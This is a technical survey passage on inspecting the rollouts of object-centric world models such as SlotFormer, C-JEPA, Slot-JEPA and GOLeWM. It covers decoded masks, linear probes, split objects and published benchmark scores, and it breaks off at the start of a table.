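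The Transformer's outputs for the last frame become the predicted slots for the next one. Residual connections carry each slot's current value forward, so the network only has to compute a change:

predicted slot n at frame t+1 = slot n at frame t + change

This keeps the slots in order, because the prediction for slot 1 starts from slot 1. The predicted slots then join the history, the oldest frame drops out, and the process repeats for as many frames as needed.

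Training minimizes the sum of two losses over K predicted frames with N slots each:

slot loss = (1/KN) Σ ‖predicted slot − encoded slot‖²

image loss = (1/K) Σ ‖decoded frame − true frame‖²

The slot loss compares slots by number, without matching them first, so slot swaps in the training videos would give the Transformer wrong targets, as they would ObjectZero. For the image loss, SAVi's frozen decoder turns the predicted slots into an image. Wu and colleagues found that this loss helps preserve color and shape but has little effect on motion. Without it, a ball could reach the right place with the wrong color. They left out the image loss on the Physion and PHYRE datasets because it needed too much memory.

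During training, the Transformer works from its own predictions for ten frames, so it learns to cope with some of its errors. Training it on the true past slots instead made the rollouts much worse. LPIPS, a measure of visible differences between images, rose from 0.080 to 0.106 on OBJ3D.

SlotFormer has two limitations that matter for inspecting plans. It predicts a single future, so if a ball could bounce either way off a corner, the rollout shows one path and gives no sign of the other. It also takes no actions as input, so it cannot predict what five pushes would do. *Slot-MPC* (Spieler, Villar-Corrales and Behnke, 2026) adds actions to a similar predictor by converting each action into a vector and combining it with the slots. Its planner still uses Hungarian matching to compare predicted slots with the slots of a goal image, because the two sets may not be in the same order.

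### Decoding each predicted slot

The most direct way to inspect a rollout is to decode it. SAVi's decoder turns each predicted slot into a picture and a mask, as it does for encoded slots, and the center of the red ball's mask gives its predicted position without a probe. The masks come from a softmax over the slots, so the red ball's mask also depends on the other slots. If the decoder wrongly assigns some of the red ball's pixels to the blue ball's slot, the red ball's mask shrinks even though its own slot is unchanged.

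Wu and colleagues scored the predicted masks on CLEVRER over rollouts of 42 frames. SAVi-dyn is SAVi with a recurrent predictor, and G-SWM is an older object-based model with more built-in assumptions. FG-mIoU is the average overlap between true and predicted object masks. The scores, in percent, were:

| | FG-ARI | FG-mIoU, as published |
|---|---|---|
| SlotFormer | 63.0 | 29.8 |
| SAVi-dyn | 64.3 | 18.3 |
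| G-SWM | 49.6 | 24.4 |

SAVi-dyn has the highest FG-ARI but the lowest overlap. Its predicted objects are blurry, so their masks spread into the background, and FG-ARI excludes background pixels. Overlap is the more useful score for someone who wants to know where a ball will be.

The published overlap scores (mIoU) are wrong. In September 2023, Wu and colleagues announced in their code repository that they had fixed an error in the mIoU calculation, which raised SlotFormer's score on CLEVRER from 29.8% to 49.4%. They state that the correction doesn't change the ranking of the methods, but the old scores aren't comparable with newer ones.

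Even the corrected score covers only objects that were present when the rollout began, because Wu and colleagues removed clips in which new objects entered later. New objects had already caused trouble for SAVi, the slot model. CLEVRER videos show up to six objects at once, and SAVi had seven slots. In a scene with few objects, the empty slots become nearly identical, so they all bind to the next object that enters. This leaves no free slot for the object after that, and SAVi misses it until something leaves. Adding random noise to the slots between frames fixed this. Without such a fix, a third ball on the table could be missing from the whole rollout, and a person checking the plan would not see that the ball was in the way.

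The quality of a decoded image also depends on the decoder. On Physion, which has textured objects and varied backgrounds, Wu and colleagues replaced SAVi with STEVE, a slot model for more complex videos. STEVE's decoder produces poor images even from the slots of real frames. The decoded rollouts on their project page look bad but still preserve collisions and falls. A blurred ball in a decoded rollout may therefore be due to the decoder rather than the prediction.

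### Why a probe may fail on predicted slots

A property probe is the second way to inspect a rollout. It is easiest to train the probe on encoded slots, where the true positions are known, and then apply it to predicted slots. However, the probe can give wrong results on predicted slots even if it is perfect on encoded ones.

Suppose a slot has only two numbers, and in every encoded slot both equal the ball's position in centimeters. The following three probes then all have an R² of 1:

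x̂ = s₁, x̂ = (s₁ + s₂)/2 and x̂ = 3s₁ − 2s₂

Now the world model predicts the slot (10.5, 9.5) for a ball that will be at 10 cm. The two numbers differ, which never happens in an encoded slot. The first probe gives 10.5 cm, the second 10 and the third 12.5. The training data could not have shown which probe to trust. A penalty on large weights, as in ridge regression, would favor the second probe here, but it can't guarantee good readouts for every kind of drift.

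A readout can also be wrong because the world model made a wrong prediction and the probe read it correctly. Comparing the position the probe gives with the center of the decoded mask would help to distinguish this from a probe error. If the mask is at 10 cm and the probe gives 12.5 cm, the error is probably in the probe, but if both give 12.5 cm, it is probably in the world model.

A probe trained on predicted slots can learn to correct the world model's errors. If the model always underestimates how far a ball rolls by 10%, a probe trained to output the ball's true future position will learn to add the missing distance. Its readouts will be accurate, but they won't show a person the shorter distance that a planner working directly with the slots will still use. To show the prediction itself, one could train the probe on predicted slots to output the positions in their decoded masks instead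 of the true positions.

### Tests of predicted object states

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MOSH-WM*, provide the closest test of object positions in SlotFormer rollouts. They gave each model six frames of OBJ3D and let it predict the next 30. They then passed the predicted and the true frames through the same frozen SAVi encoder and compared the objects' centers. This avoids the problem of unfamiliar slots, since the encoder computes new slots from each predicted image. It also means that the positions come from those new slots, and not from the predicted slots themselves. The errors, in thousandths of normalized image coordinates, were:

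| | Center, average | Center, last frame | Velocity | Distance between objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SlotFormer | 5.6 | 10.6 | 1.6 | 7.0 |
| SAVi-dyn | 6.0 | 11.0 | 1.4 | 7.2 |
| MOSH-WM | 4.7 | 9.6 | 1.3 | 5.9 |

If the coordinates run from 0 to 1 across the image, SlotFormer's average error in the last frame would be about 0.6 cm on a table 60 cm wide. The error for the moving ball could be much larger, because each OBJ3D video starts with only one moving ball and three to five objects at rest. Objects that never move are easy to predict, so they lower the average.

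SlotFormer predicts positions better than SAVi-dyn but velocities worse. Its positions may jitter more from frame to frame, and subtracting them amplifies such errors.

Wang and colleagues' own model computes a position-like state from each slot's mask and a momentum-like state from its changes, and keeps appearance separate. This makes it clearer where to look for motion, but a learned network transforms the position-like state, so the resulting numbers are not coordinates. The model's lower errors may be partly due to its training, which included rollouts of up to 30 frames and a loss on the paths of object centers. The original SlotFormer trained on ten-frame rollouts without this loss.

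Wu and colleagues found a direct sign that late predictions differ from early ones. On Physion, they trained a readout on both observed and predicted slots. The readout overfitted severely when they used all 150 video frames, of which the model had observed only the first 45. They attribute this to artifacts that build up late in the rollout, so they fitted the readout to only the first 75 frames. Because the model uses every third frame, this left ten of the 35 predicted frames.

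Evidence from models without object slots is mixed. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a study of planning with LeWM, trained a decoder on encoded scene vectors and then on predicted ones as well. It reports only a moderate loss of image quality for predicted vectors, with a structural similarity of 0.983 out of 1. The predicted vectors therefore kept most of the visual information, but a decoder trained only on encoded vectors might not have recovered it.

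*PonderPounce-WM* (2026) tests readouts at several horizons in a robot model. It uses "slot" for a vector that represents a future moment rather than an object. Separate ridge probes explained 39% of the variance in changes after half a second, 52% after one second and 59% after two. Each vector was less informative about moments further from its own. A probe for one horizon may therefore work poorly at another, although this experiment did not apply one probe to several vectors.

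Another approach is to make the properties easy to read while training the world model. *Improving World Models using Deep Supervision with Linear Probes* (2025) adds a linear probe's error to the training loss of a world model for a game in which a bird flies between pipes. Properties such as the bird's height and velocity became easier to read, and predicted states drifted less from real ones, but only while the bird was flying between pipes. If the same holds for slots, the readouts would improve most between collisions, when they are least needed.

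None of these experiments trains a probe on encoded object slots and measures its error on predicted slots at each step. This test would require little more in a simulator than the existing models and a record of the objects' true positions.

### Readouts for a single event

The third way to inspect a rollout is to train a readout that answers one question about it, such as whether two objects will touch. Wu and colleagues tested this on three datasets:

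| | Without predicted frames | With predicted frames |
|---|---|---|
| CLEVRER, predictive questions | 87.3% | 93.3% |
| Physion, will the objects touch? | 65.2% | 67.1% |
| PHYRE, planning score | 80.7 | 82.0 |

On CLEVRER, a Transformer called Aloe receives the slots and the words of a question about a video. One such question is whether a green object will collide with a purple cylinder. SlotFormer correctly predicted that the green object would first hit a brown cylinder, which led to the collision with the purple one. Using predicted slots reduced the share of wrong answers from 12.7% to 6.7%, which is good evidence that the rollouts contain useful information about future events.

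The gain on Physion was much smaller. The task is to predict whether a red object will touch a yellow one, which people do correctly 74.7% of the time. Most of SlotFormer's accuracy came from the observed frames alone, so a correct answer is weak evidence that the rollout was accurate. SlotFormer's accuracy ranged from 55.6% in the dominoes scenario to 77.3% in the scenario where objects support each other.

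The Physion readout examines every pair of slots in every frame and keeps the highest outputs, so one could look up which pair and which frame contributed most to an answer. If the answer is that the red and yellow objects will touch, but the strongest pair is the red object and the floor, that would be a reason to distrust the answer. Wu and colleagues report only the accuracy of the answers.

In PHYRE, the task is to place a red ball in a two-dimensional scene so that a green ball touches a certain object. SlotFormer doesn't need an action as input because the placed ball is visible in the first image. A classifier uses the predicted slots to rank 10,000 possible placements. The planning score is higher when tasks are solved in fewer attempts, and random choices score 13.7. Predicting the future raised the score by 1.3 points over a classifier that saw only the first frame, about as much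 as the standard deviation of 1.1. The first-frame classifier had evidently learned to recognize most good placements without predicting the future.

A readout can correctly predict whether two objects will touch even when the world model gets their paths wrong. Suppose a red ball at 10 cm rolls right at 2 cm per frame toward a blue ball resting at 20 cm. The balls touch when their centers are 2 cm apart, so they collide after four frames. If the world model predicts a speed of only 1 cm per frame, they collide after eight. A readout of whether the balls touch within ten frames would give the correct answer, yes, in both cases. But after four frames the predicted red ball is at 14 cm instead of 18, and the predicted blue ball won't move for another four frames. By frame ten, the real blue ball might have fallen to the floor while the predicted one is still on the table.

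The answer also doesn't reveal slot swaps, because Wu and colleagues designed the Physion readout so that slot order doesn't affect its answer. If slots 1 and 2 exchange the red and blue balls, the answer stays the same, but a display that follows slot 1 shows the wrong ball.

### Causal-JEPA: predicting hidden objects from the others

SlotFormer can often reduce its loss by continuing each object's current motion, because most objects in most frames are not colliding with anything. In *Causal-JEPA*, Nam, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this shortcut during training by hiding the slot values of some objects in every observed frame except the first. The model, C-JEPA, must then fill in the hidden values and predict the future slots of all objects.

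Suppose the blue ball is hidden after frame 1. The red ball rolls toward it, stops abruptly in frame 4, and the blue ball must have been hit. To fill in the blue ball's slots, the model has to use the red ball's. The slot from the first frame serves as an identity anchor. Since slots have no numbers that the model could use, it would otherwise not know which object is missing. For a hidden slot i at time τ, the input is

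hidden input = linear map of slot i in the first frame + code for time τ

After training, the model receives all the observed slots and predicts only future ones. It has no image loss and compares its predictions only with encoded slots.

Nam and colleagues tested it on CLEVRER with Aloe. Counterfactual questions ask what would have happened if an object had been absent. The accuracies per question, in percent, were:

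| Model | Slots from | All questions | Predictive | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, nothing hidden | VideoSAUR | 82.8 | 75.0 | 47.7 |
| C-JEPA, up to 4 objects hidden | VideoSAUR | 89.4 | 86.9 | 68.8 |
| Same model, nothing hidden | SAVi | 77.3 | 70.5 | 41.1 |
| C-JEPA, up to 2 objects hidden | SAVi | 83.9 | 77.3 | 60.2 |
| C-JEPA, up to 4 objects hidden | SAVi | 73.3 | 59.9 | 34.1 |
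| SlotFormer | SAVi | 79.4 | 70.8 | 47.3 |
| SlotFormer without image loss | SAVi | 44.9 | 23.8 | 11.1 |

The 70.8% for SlotFormer is far below the 93.3% that Wu and colleagues reported for the same type of question. Nam and colleagues retrained SlotFormer and scored it on the validation videos because the official test server was unavailable. The difference seems too large to come from the choice of videos alone, so the numbers are best compared only within each study.

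Hiding objects clearly helps, but how much depends on which model produces the slots. Hiding up to four objects worked best with VideoSAUR, but with SAVi it was worse than hiding nothing. It is less clear whether whole objects need to be hidden. With VideoSAUR, hiding up to two whole objects gave 50.3% on counterfactual questions, while hiding a similar share of individual slots at random times gave 65.8%. At a higher share, hiding whole objects did better, with 63.6% compared with 51.1% for random slots.

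SlotFormer's collapse without the image loss is surprising, since Wu and colleagues had found that this loss has little effect on motion. The collapse may be partly because CLEVRER questions identify objects by properties such as color and shape. A rollout with accurate paths but unreliable colors would do little to help answer what happens to "the green object".

C-JEPA's predictor doesn't produce images, so a person needs the slot encoder's decoder or a probe to see where the model predicts an object will go. Nam and colleagues compare rollouts for a few selected PHYRE scenes, without scoring them. When the model was trained without hidden objects, an early collision in its rollouts sometimes failed to affect another object's later fall. C-JEPA's rollouts were more plausible, even when they didn't match the true paths exactly.

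Nam and colleagues also examine which slots the model attends to when it predicts an object. In one example, C-JEPA attended mostly to the object involved in the interaction, while the version trained without hiding objects spread its attention more widely. Wu and colleagues made similar maps for SlotFormer. When a purple cube was about to hit a yellow sphere, SlotFormer predicted the cube by attending to the sphere and to the cube's previous collision. For a cylinder that wasn't involved, it attended only to the cylinder itself. Nam and colleagues rightly warn against treating such maps as causal graphs.

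C-JEPA would allow a more direct test, in which one could hide the blue ball's recent slots and see whether the red ball's predicted path changes. For most models this input would be unlike anything in training, but C-JEPA is trained with some objects hidden. The test would probably understate the blue ball's influence, because the model can partly infer the hidden slots from the other objects.

### Slot-JEPA: fixed slots and predicted masks

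Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Slot-JEPA*, take a different approach, in which the slots don't change from frame to frame at all. The model extracts 16 slots from a set of reference frames and keeps them fixed while it plans. Only the masks change. If mₖₙ is the share of image patch n that belongs to slot k, the model approximates the patch's features as

features of patch n ≈ Σₖ mₖₙ sₖ

When the red ball rolls to the right, its slot stays the same and its mask moves. The predictor uses an action, the current masks, and five observed transitions to predict the next set of masks. It selects these transitions from memory partly because their masks had areas and centers similar to those of the current masks.

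To plan, the system compares the predicted masks with the masks of a goal image. Comparing them patch by patch gives little guidance when the masks don't overlap, because a ball 10 cm from its goal gets about the same score as one 30 cm away. Wen and colleagues add a transport cost, which measures how far the contents of one mask must move to form the other. This cost also allows for masks that grow or shrink.

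With 50 trials per task, Slot-JEPA succeeded in 92% of PushT trials, compared with 88% for LeWM and 74% for DINO-WM, a model that predicts the features of every patch. When the pushed object had a new shape, Slot-JEPA succeeded in 58% of trials, LeWM in 30% and DINO-WM in 28%. On a simulated robot arm, Slot-JEPA completed 93 of 108 tasks, while a patch-based model, V-JEPA 2.1, completed 38. Giving V-JEPA 2.1 the same kind of memory raised its total to 63, so almost half of Slot-JEPA's advantage did not require slots.

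The main advantage for inspection is that the planner uses the masks themselves. A person who looks at the red ball's predicted mask sees the same information that the planner compares with the goal, without needing a decoder or probe. Positions and velocities in the image can again be computed from the centers of the masks. Because the current, predicted and goal masks all refer to the same fixed slots, the slots don't need to be matched between them. The slot that encodes an object's appearance never changes during the rollout, so the ball's color can't drift, but the slot also can't represent a real change in appearance, such as a lamp turning on.

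Wen and colleagues also use predicted masks to find which slots represent moving things. They apply the predictor to 128 sample transitions and measure how much each mask changes. In their maze tasks, the slots with large changes followed the moving agent, and those with small changes matched the walls. The planner then used the wall slots as a map of obstacles. A person could use the same method to label slots before inspecting a plan.

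Wen and colleagues acknowledge that a slot in this system may merge several objects or contain only part of one. Suppose two balls of equal size, at 10 and 30 cm, share a slot. The center of their mask is at 20 cm, where there is no ball. If one ball rolls 4 cm to the right, the center moves only 2 cm. The full mask would still show two separate spots, so it is safer to use than its center. On the robot arm, each of the three cameras has its own set of slots, so someone who wants to follow a cup has to find it in each set.

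Wen and colleagues argue that predicted masks let people see "which object or region is expected to move and where". The masks in their examples follow the right regions, but all the examples come from plans that succeeded. They also compared the predicted distance to the goal with the distance measured from the camera images after each action. The rank correlation was between 0.67 and 0.87, depending on the camera, compared with 0.51 to 0.61 for V-JEPA 2.1. This distance combines all the slots, so it could be roughly right even if the mask of one small object is wrong. A better test would be to show people the predicted masks of both successful and failed plans before execution and measure how often they could tell which plans would fail.

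## Objects split across slots: VideoSAUR and SlotContrast on PushT

When two slots each hold part of one object, each may give an accurate position for its part, but neither gives the position of the whole object. *Better Slots, Better Worlds* (Nazirjonov et al., August 2026) reports such splits in the slot model VideoSAUR, while SlotContrast gave each object its own slot. Planning still worked fairly well with both.

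### The task and the two slot models

PushT is a simulated scene viewed from above, with a round pusher, a T-shaped block and a T-shaped mark showing where the block should go. An attempt succeeds if the combined position error of the pusher and the block is under 20 pixels and the block's angle is off by less than 20 degrees. Random actions succeed in 2% of attempts.

The planner receives an image of the goal. It samples 300 action sequences, uses the world model to predict the slots each would lead to, and keeps the 30 sequences whose final slots are closest to the slots of the goal image. It then samples new sequences similar to these and repeats the process, for 30 rounds in all.

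VideoSAUR and SlotContrast both compute slots from the features of a frozen vision network and carry those slots from frame to frame. Zadaianchuk, Seitzer and Martius (2023), in *Object-Centric Learning for Real-World Videos by Predicting Temporal Feature Similarities*, trained VideoSAUR to predict, for each image patch, where patches with similar features will be in a later frame. Parts of one object usually move together, so the prediction is easier if they share a slot. SlotContrast's training objective instead favors slots that stay similar from one frame to the next.

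On PushT, SlotContrast put the pusher, the block and the goal mark in separate slots. VideoSAUR divided the image into what Nazirjonov and colleagues call "Voronoi-like regions", in which each point belongs to the nearest of a few centers. Its slots split the objects and mixed them with background.

It is not clear which difference between the models caused this. Nazirjonov and colleagues used a newer vision network with SlotContrast, and VideoSAUR's standard decoder may also contribute. Zadaianchuk and colleagues acknowledge that this decoder does less to encourage one slot per object, and that some training runs combining it with an ordinary reconstruction loss found no objects.

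### A still bar that seems to move

Suppose a bar lies still on a line from 0 to 10. Slot 1 holds the part from 0 to 4, whose center is 2, and slot 2 holds the part from 4 to 10, whose center is 7. The bar's true center is 5, so neither readout is right, and their plain average, 4.5, is also wrong. Weighting each center by the length of its part (or by its area, in an image) gives the correct position:

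(4 × 2 + 6 × 7) / 10 = 5

If the border between the slots moves to 6 in the next frame, the centers become 3 and 8. Both have moved right by 1, as if something had pushed the bar. Comparing the two slots doesn't reveal the error, because both centers shift by the same amount.

| Bar | Border | Center, slot 1 | Center, slot 2 | Weighted center |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | 4 | 2 | 7 | 5 |
| 0 to 10 | 6 | 3 | 8 | 5 |
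| 2 to 12 | 4 | 3 | 8 | 7 |

In the last row, the bar itself moves by 2 while the border stays at 4, as it would if the slots stood for fixed regions of the image. The two centers are again 3 and 8, so they can't distinguish a still bar from a moving one. The lengths of the parts can, since they are 6 and 4 when the bar is still and 2 and 8 when it moves.

The weighted center is correct only if we know which slots hold the bar and their masks end where the bar ends. If slot 2 also covers some background and extends from 4 to 14, its center is 9, and the weighted center is (4 × 2 + 10 × 9) / 14 = 7 instead of 5. With VideoSAUR on PushT, we don't know which slots hold the block, and their masks don't end at its edges, so combining the masks would not reliably give the block's position.

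### How splits affect matching and probes

One-to-one matching pairs the bar with a single slot. If the matching uses position errors, it pairs the bar with slot 2 when the border is at 4, because slot 2 is off by 2 and slot 1 by 3. When the border moves to 6, it pairs the bar with slot 1, which now has the smaller error. The reported error is 2 both times, although the matched readout has jumped from 7 to 3. The surplus slot isn't scored, as with any spare slot, although a person would see it as a second bar. When researchers train a probe with this matching, the surplus slot doesn't contribute to the loss either, so the probe never learns what to output for it.

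*Adaptive Slot Attention* reports a test that does count surplus slots as errors. Its MLP probe predicted the category of each object in MOVi-C scenes, which have up to ten objects. Recall is the share of objects that it got right, and precision is the share of its predictions that were right. The Jaccard index penalizes both missed objects and surplus predictions. All scores are in percent:

| Slots | Recall | Precision | Jaccard index |
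|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 36.2 | 74.9 | 36.2 |
| 6 | 58.6 | 60.7 | 51.4 |
| 9 | 70.3 | 48.6 | 47.9 |
| 11 | 77.9 | 44.0 | 44.0 |
| Chosen for each image | 59.3 | 63.1 | 54.1 |

With 11 slots, the probe found the most objects, so this model would rank first on recall alone. But more than half of the probe's predictions were wrong, which made this model's display the most misleading. Some of the wrong predictions probably came from slots on the background rather than from split objects.

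Splits affect some properties more than others. Both halves of a gray block are gray, so its color is still readable. Its size is not, because a slot that holds 4 units of a 10-unit bar may look just like a slot that holds a whole bar of length 4. Orientation is a particular problem on PushT, where the angle must be right within 20 degrees. The T's crossbar is a rectangle, which looks the same after half a turn, so the crossbar alone can't show which way the T points. The slot may hold more information than its mask suggests, since the features of a patch also carry some information about the patches around it.

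A probe can learn to correct a split that is always the same. If slot 1 always holds the left 4 units of a 10-unit bar that doesn't rotate, the bar's center is always 3 units to the right of the slot's center, and a linear probe can learn to add 3. Even a moving border is manageable if the slot also encodes the length of its part:

bar center = center of slot 1 − (length of slot 1) / 2 + 5

This gives 5, 5 and 7 for the three rows of the first table, all correct. But it works only because every bar has length 10. With bars of different lengths, slot 1 alone doesn't contain the answer unless it also encodes information about the rest of the bar. The signs are also reversed for a slot with the right-hand part, so a shared probe needs information about which end the slot represents.

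The block in PushT always has the same size and shape during training, so a probe could score well on split slots by learning this block's dimensions and then fail on a different block.

### Choosing the number of slots

In *Bridging the Gap to Real-World Object-Centric Learning*, DINOSAUR tended to split objects into parts when it had too many slots and to group related objects when it had too few. The most systematic evidence comes from *Sensitivity of Slot-Based Object-Centric Models to their Number of Slots* (Zimmermann, van Steenkiste and colleagues, 2023), which tested 225 combinations of training and test slot numbers on CLEVR, where eleven slots are enough for ten objects and the background. Models trained with many more slots split the objects, sometimes along natural lines such as the sides of a cube. Models trained with too few merged some objects and split others.

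Changing the number of slots after training fixed neither problem. But when a model was trained with about the right number, adding slots at test time did little harm. It is therefore safer to train with about the right number and add slots later than to train with too many from the start.

FG-ARI alone can't tell whether a model splits objects or merges them. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore divide it into two scores. In the notation used earlier for FG-ARI, they are:

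precision = (P − E) / (M − E) and recall = (P − E) / (T − E)

Precision is high when pixels that share a mask belong to the same object, and recall is high when pixels of the same object share a mask. In the 16-pixel scene with the red ball split evenly between two slots, FG-ARI is 0.70, precision is 1 and recall is 0.53. The combination of perfect precision and low recall shows that the error is a split.

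Reconstruction quality can't replace these scores. Across the CLEVR models, it correlated at 0.88 with precision but only 0.45 with ARI. A model can reconstruct a cube accurately from two slots, so a reconstruction loss does little to penalize splitting the cube between them.

The number of slots doesn't explain the splits on PushT. Nam and colleagues, whose planning model Nazirjonov and colleagues built on, gave VideoSAUR four slots, exactly enough for the three objects and the background.

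### Adding, merging and dropping slots

SlotContrast also splits objects in more varied videos. *Reconstruction-Guided Slot Curriculum* (Moon, Seong and Heo, 2026) shows it dividing a person into torso, head and arm. On YouTube-VIS, SlotContrast used an average of 1.38 slots per detected object, counting only slots with at least half their area inside the object. The paper's method, SlotCurri, starts training with two slots and later copies the slots with the largest reconstruction errors, altering the copies slightly so that they can specialize. This reduced the average to 1.26 and raised FG-ARI from 38.0 to 44.8, although two other changes to the method contributed to the higher score. On MOVi-E, where the main difficulty is separating many small objects, FG-ARI rose by less than one point.

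Another approach, from *When Slots Compete* (Chatzisavvas, Rigas and colleagues, 2026), is to merge two slots after they have formed if their attention maps overlap strongly. The method adds their maps and averages their vectors, weighting each vector by its slot's total attention. With DINOSAUR on MOVi-C, merging only at test time raised mBO from 42.4 to 44.5, and merging during training as well raised it to 48.4.

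This method would not repair the bar, because it does not detect a clean split. The overlap is 1/3 if both slots attend equally to every part of the bar, but 0 if one slot takes everything up to 4 and the other takes the rest. Averaging also works better for some properties than for others. If a slot encoded its center and length directly, merging the two halves would give the correct center, 5, but a length of (4 × 4 + 6 × 6) / 10 = 5.2 instead of 10. Training with merged slots might teach a model to avoid this error. Chatzisavvas and colleagues report that merging also helped with object recognition, which they score partly by how well predicted bounding boxes overlap the true ones. A box of the wrong size would lower that overlap.

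They leave FG-ARI out of their results because it favors models that merge too much. Merging raised FG-ARI on MOVi-E from 32.2 to 64.1, a gain they consider misleading. Moon and colleagues, by contrast, treat a higher FG-ARI as direct evidence of fewer splits. Reporting precision and recall separately would make such gains easier to interpret.

*Adaptive Slot Attention* drops slots instead. A small network selects which slots to keep, and training penalizes the number kept. Dropping slot 1 would remove the second bar from the display, but it would not by itself move slot 2's readout from 7 to 5, because slot 2 would also have to be trained to represent the whole object. In the category test, choosing the slots for each image gave a Jaccard index of 54.1%, a small improvement over the 51.4% for the best fixed number.

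A changing number of slots would also complicate a world model. If a slot disappears in one frame and returns in another, the predictor has no fixed target for it, and the planner may have to compare three predicted slots with four goal slots.

### Slot quality and planning success

To find out whether cleaner slots help planning, Nazirjonov and colleagues saved SlotContrast at several points in its training and trained a world model on each version. On PushT, planning success correlated closely with slot quality, measured over whole videos by FG-ARI (r = 0.96) and mBO (r = 0.94). The gains leveled off once the slots were good. These correlations don't isolate the effect of clean masks, because later versions of SlotContrast also had more time to learn everything else a slot can encode.

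On OGBench-Cube, where a robot arm has to move a cube, the gains leveled off much earlier. Success there depends only on whether the cube ends up within 4 cm of its goal, and random actions succeed 48% of the time. The mask scores depend mostly on the arm, which is much larger than the cube, so they can be nearly perfect even when the cube is split between two slots. For example, if the arm covers 95 pixels and the cube 5, splitting the cube lowers FG-ARI only from 1 to 0.99, while splitting the arm in half lowers it to 0.16.

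Nazirjonov and colleagues then compared SlotContrast with VideoSAUR on PushT. They varied two additions from Nam and colleagues' model: hiding some slots during training, and giving the model the pusher's own state as four extra numbers. The success rates, in percent, were:

| Slot model | Pusher's state | No slots hidden | One hidden | Two hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SlotContrast | No | 84.7 | 72.0 | 34.0 |
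| SlotContrast | Yes | 85.3 | 82.7 | 82.7 |
| VideoSAUR | No | 74.7 | 52.0 | 49.3 |
| VideoSAUR | Yes | 73.3 | 85.3 | 83.3 |

SlotContrast led VideoSAUR by 10 points when neither model had either addition. VideoSAUR with both additions reached 85.3%, about the same as SlotContrast's 84.7% without them. Each average covers 150 attempts (three random seeds with 50 goals each), so the difference is about one attempt.

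Hiding slots helped only when the model used VideoSAUR and received the pusher's state. Nazirjonov and colleagues suspect that in that setting the model relied on this state as a shortcut instead of learning how the objects interact. Nam and colleagues had introduced hiding to teach interactions, but their theoretical analysis assumes that each slot corresponds to one coherent object, which isn't true of VideoSAUR's slots on PushT. If a slot with half the block is hidden, another slot may still show the other half, so the model can fill in the missing half without using information about the pusher.

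### Good plans from unreadable slots

A model can evidently plan well with slots that a person can't read as objects. Planning only requires the distance between predicted and goal slots to shrink as the scene approaches the goal. If the slot model always splits a bar the same way when the bar is in a given position, a rollout that ends with the bar at the goal will produce the same two half-bars as the goal image. The planner doesn't have to compute that the bar's center is at 5. With VideoSAUR, the planner also uses Hungarian matching to pair predicted slots with goal slots at every planning step, so the slots don't need to be in a fixed order.

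Planning success is therefore weak evidence that a person could inspect the plans. Nazirjonov and colleagues trained no probes for the block's position or angle, so their study doesn't show how much more accurate SlotContrast's readouts would be. The masks give good reason to expect better accuracy, especially for positions read directly from them. The advantage could be smaller for a trained probe, because the block's fixed shape makes regular splits easier to correct.

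A later result on PushT also suggests that high success doesn't require complete masks. Donninelli and Panizon reached 96.1% success with four slots in GOLeWM, although some of its masks covered only a small patch of the block. They compared masks from three training runs and said that these examples don't establish whether better attention masks go with better planning.

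## GOLeWM: which slot carries the state of which object

Planning on PushT can succeed even when slots split the block, so success rates don't show which slot encodes which object's state. GOLeWM, which Donninelli and Panizon published as a preprint on December 1, 2026, tests this more directly. They trained probes to read the pusher's position, the block's position and the block's angle from each slot separately. An object's own slot usually gave the best readout, but other slots, even the background slot, often gave a good one too.

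### Two predictors for one set of slots

GOLeWM uses a small convolutional network and Slot Attention to turn each image into slots of 128 numbers each, with four slots for PushT. Each slot starts from its own learned value instead of a random draw, so slot 1 starts the same way in every image. GOLeWM encodes each image separately, without carrying slots over from the previous frame.

Two predictors use these slots. A Transformer combines all the slots into a scene vector of 192 numbers, and the first predictor estimates the next scene vector from earlier ones and the actions. The second predictor estimates the next slots. It computes a change for each slot, using first the other slots and the action at the same time step and then the slot's own history, and adds this change to the slot's latest value.

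GOLeWM doesn't reconstruct the image, so it could make its predictions perfect by giving every image the same representation. To prevent this, it uses SIGReg, a loss from LeWM that pushes the scene vectors toward a Gaussian distribution with equal variance in every direction. Another loss, content contrast, trains the slot with a given number to attend to similar content in all frames and videos.

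To plan, GOLeWM encodes the current image and the goal image and searches for actions that minimize the distance between the final predicted slots and the goal slots:

cost = Σₖ ‖predicted slot k − goal slot k‖²

It compares slots by number, without matching them first, so slot 1 has to hold the same thing in both images.

Donninelli and Panizon tested GOLeWM on four simulated tasks. Besides PushT and OGBench-Cube, these were Two-Room, in which an agent has to go through a door, and Reacher, in which an arm with two joints has to match a target pose. Most of the scores for other models come from Zhao, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *Sub-JEPA*, which presents a variant of LeWM with a looser version of SIGReg. The success rates, in percent, were:

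| | Two-Room | Reacher | PushT | OGBench-Cube | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOLeWM, planning with slots | 99.8 | 83.6 | 96.1 | 92.0 | 92.9 |
| GOLeWM, planning with the scene vector | 89.8 | 83.0 | 88.1 | 71.3 | 83.1 |
| Slots trained by reconstructing images | 99.8 | 84.7 | 81.0 | 63.9 | 82.3 |
| Sub-JEPA | 95.0 | 84.0 | 89.0 | 76.3 | 86.1 |
| DINO-WM | 100.0 | 79.0 | 74.0 | 86.0 | 84.8 |
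| LeWM | 84.3 | 82.7 | 84.7 | 67.3 | 79.8 |

GOLeWM's lead over LeWM on PushT is less certain than it looks. The 84.7% for LeWM comes from a rerun by Zhao and colleagues, while *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) reports 96.0% for LeWM, practically the same as GOLeWM. The comparison between the first two rows is more reliable, because both use the same trained models. Planning with slots was better by 20.7 points on OGBench-Cube.

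The scene vector still matters for training. In single training runs on PushT, removing its predictor lowered success from 98.3% to 56.0%, and removing SIGReg lowered it to 1.3%. Removing content contrast made the masks overlap more but lowered success only to 97.0%.

GOLeWM has no decoder, so a person can't turn its predicted slots into pictures, as one can with SlotFormer. Future frames have no attention masks either, because Slot Attention computes them from an image. Inspecting one of GOLeWM's plans object by object therefore requires a probe.

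### Reading every object from every slot

For each of three training runs, Donninelli and Panizon sampled 4,000 PushT frames, trained probes on 2,800 and tested them on the other 1,200. They used linear probes and MLPs with one hidden layer of 256 units. Because slot numbers have stable roles within a run, each slot could have its own probes, and no matching was necessary. The scores are Pearson r, averaged over the horizontal and vertical coordinates for positions. In run 2 they were as follows, with the linear probe first and the MLP second:

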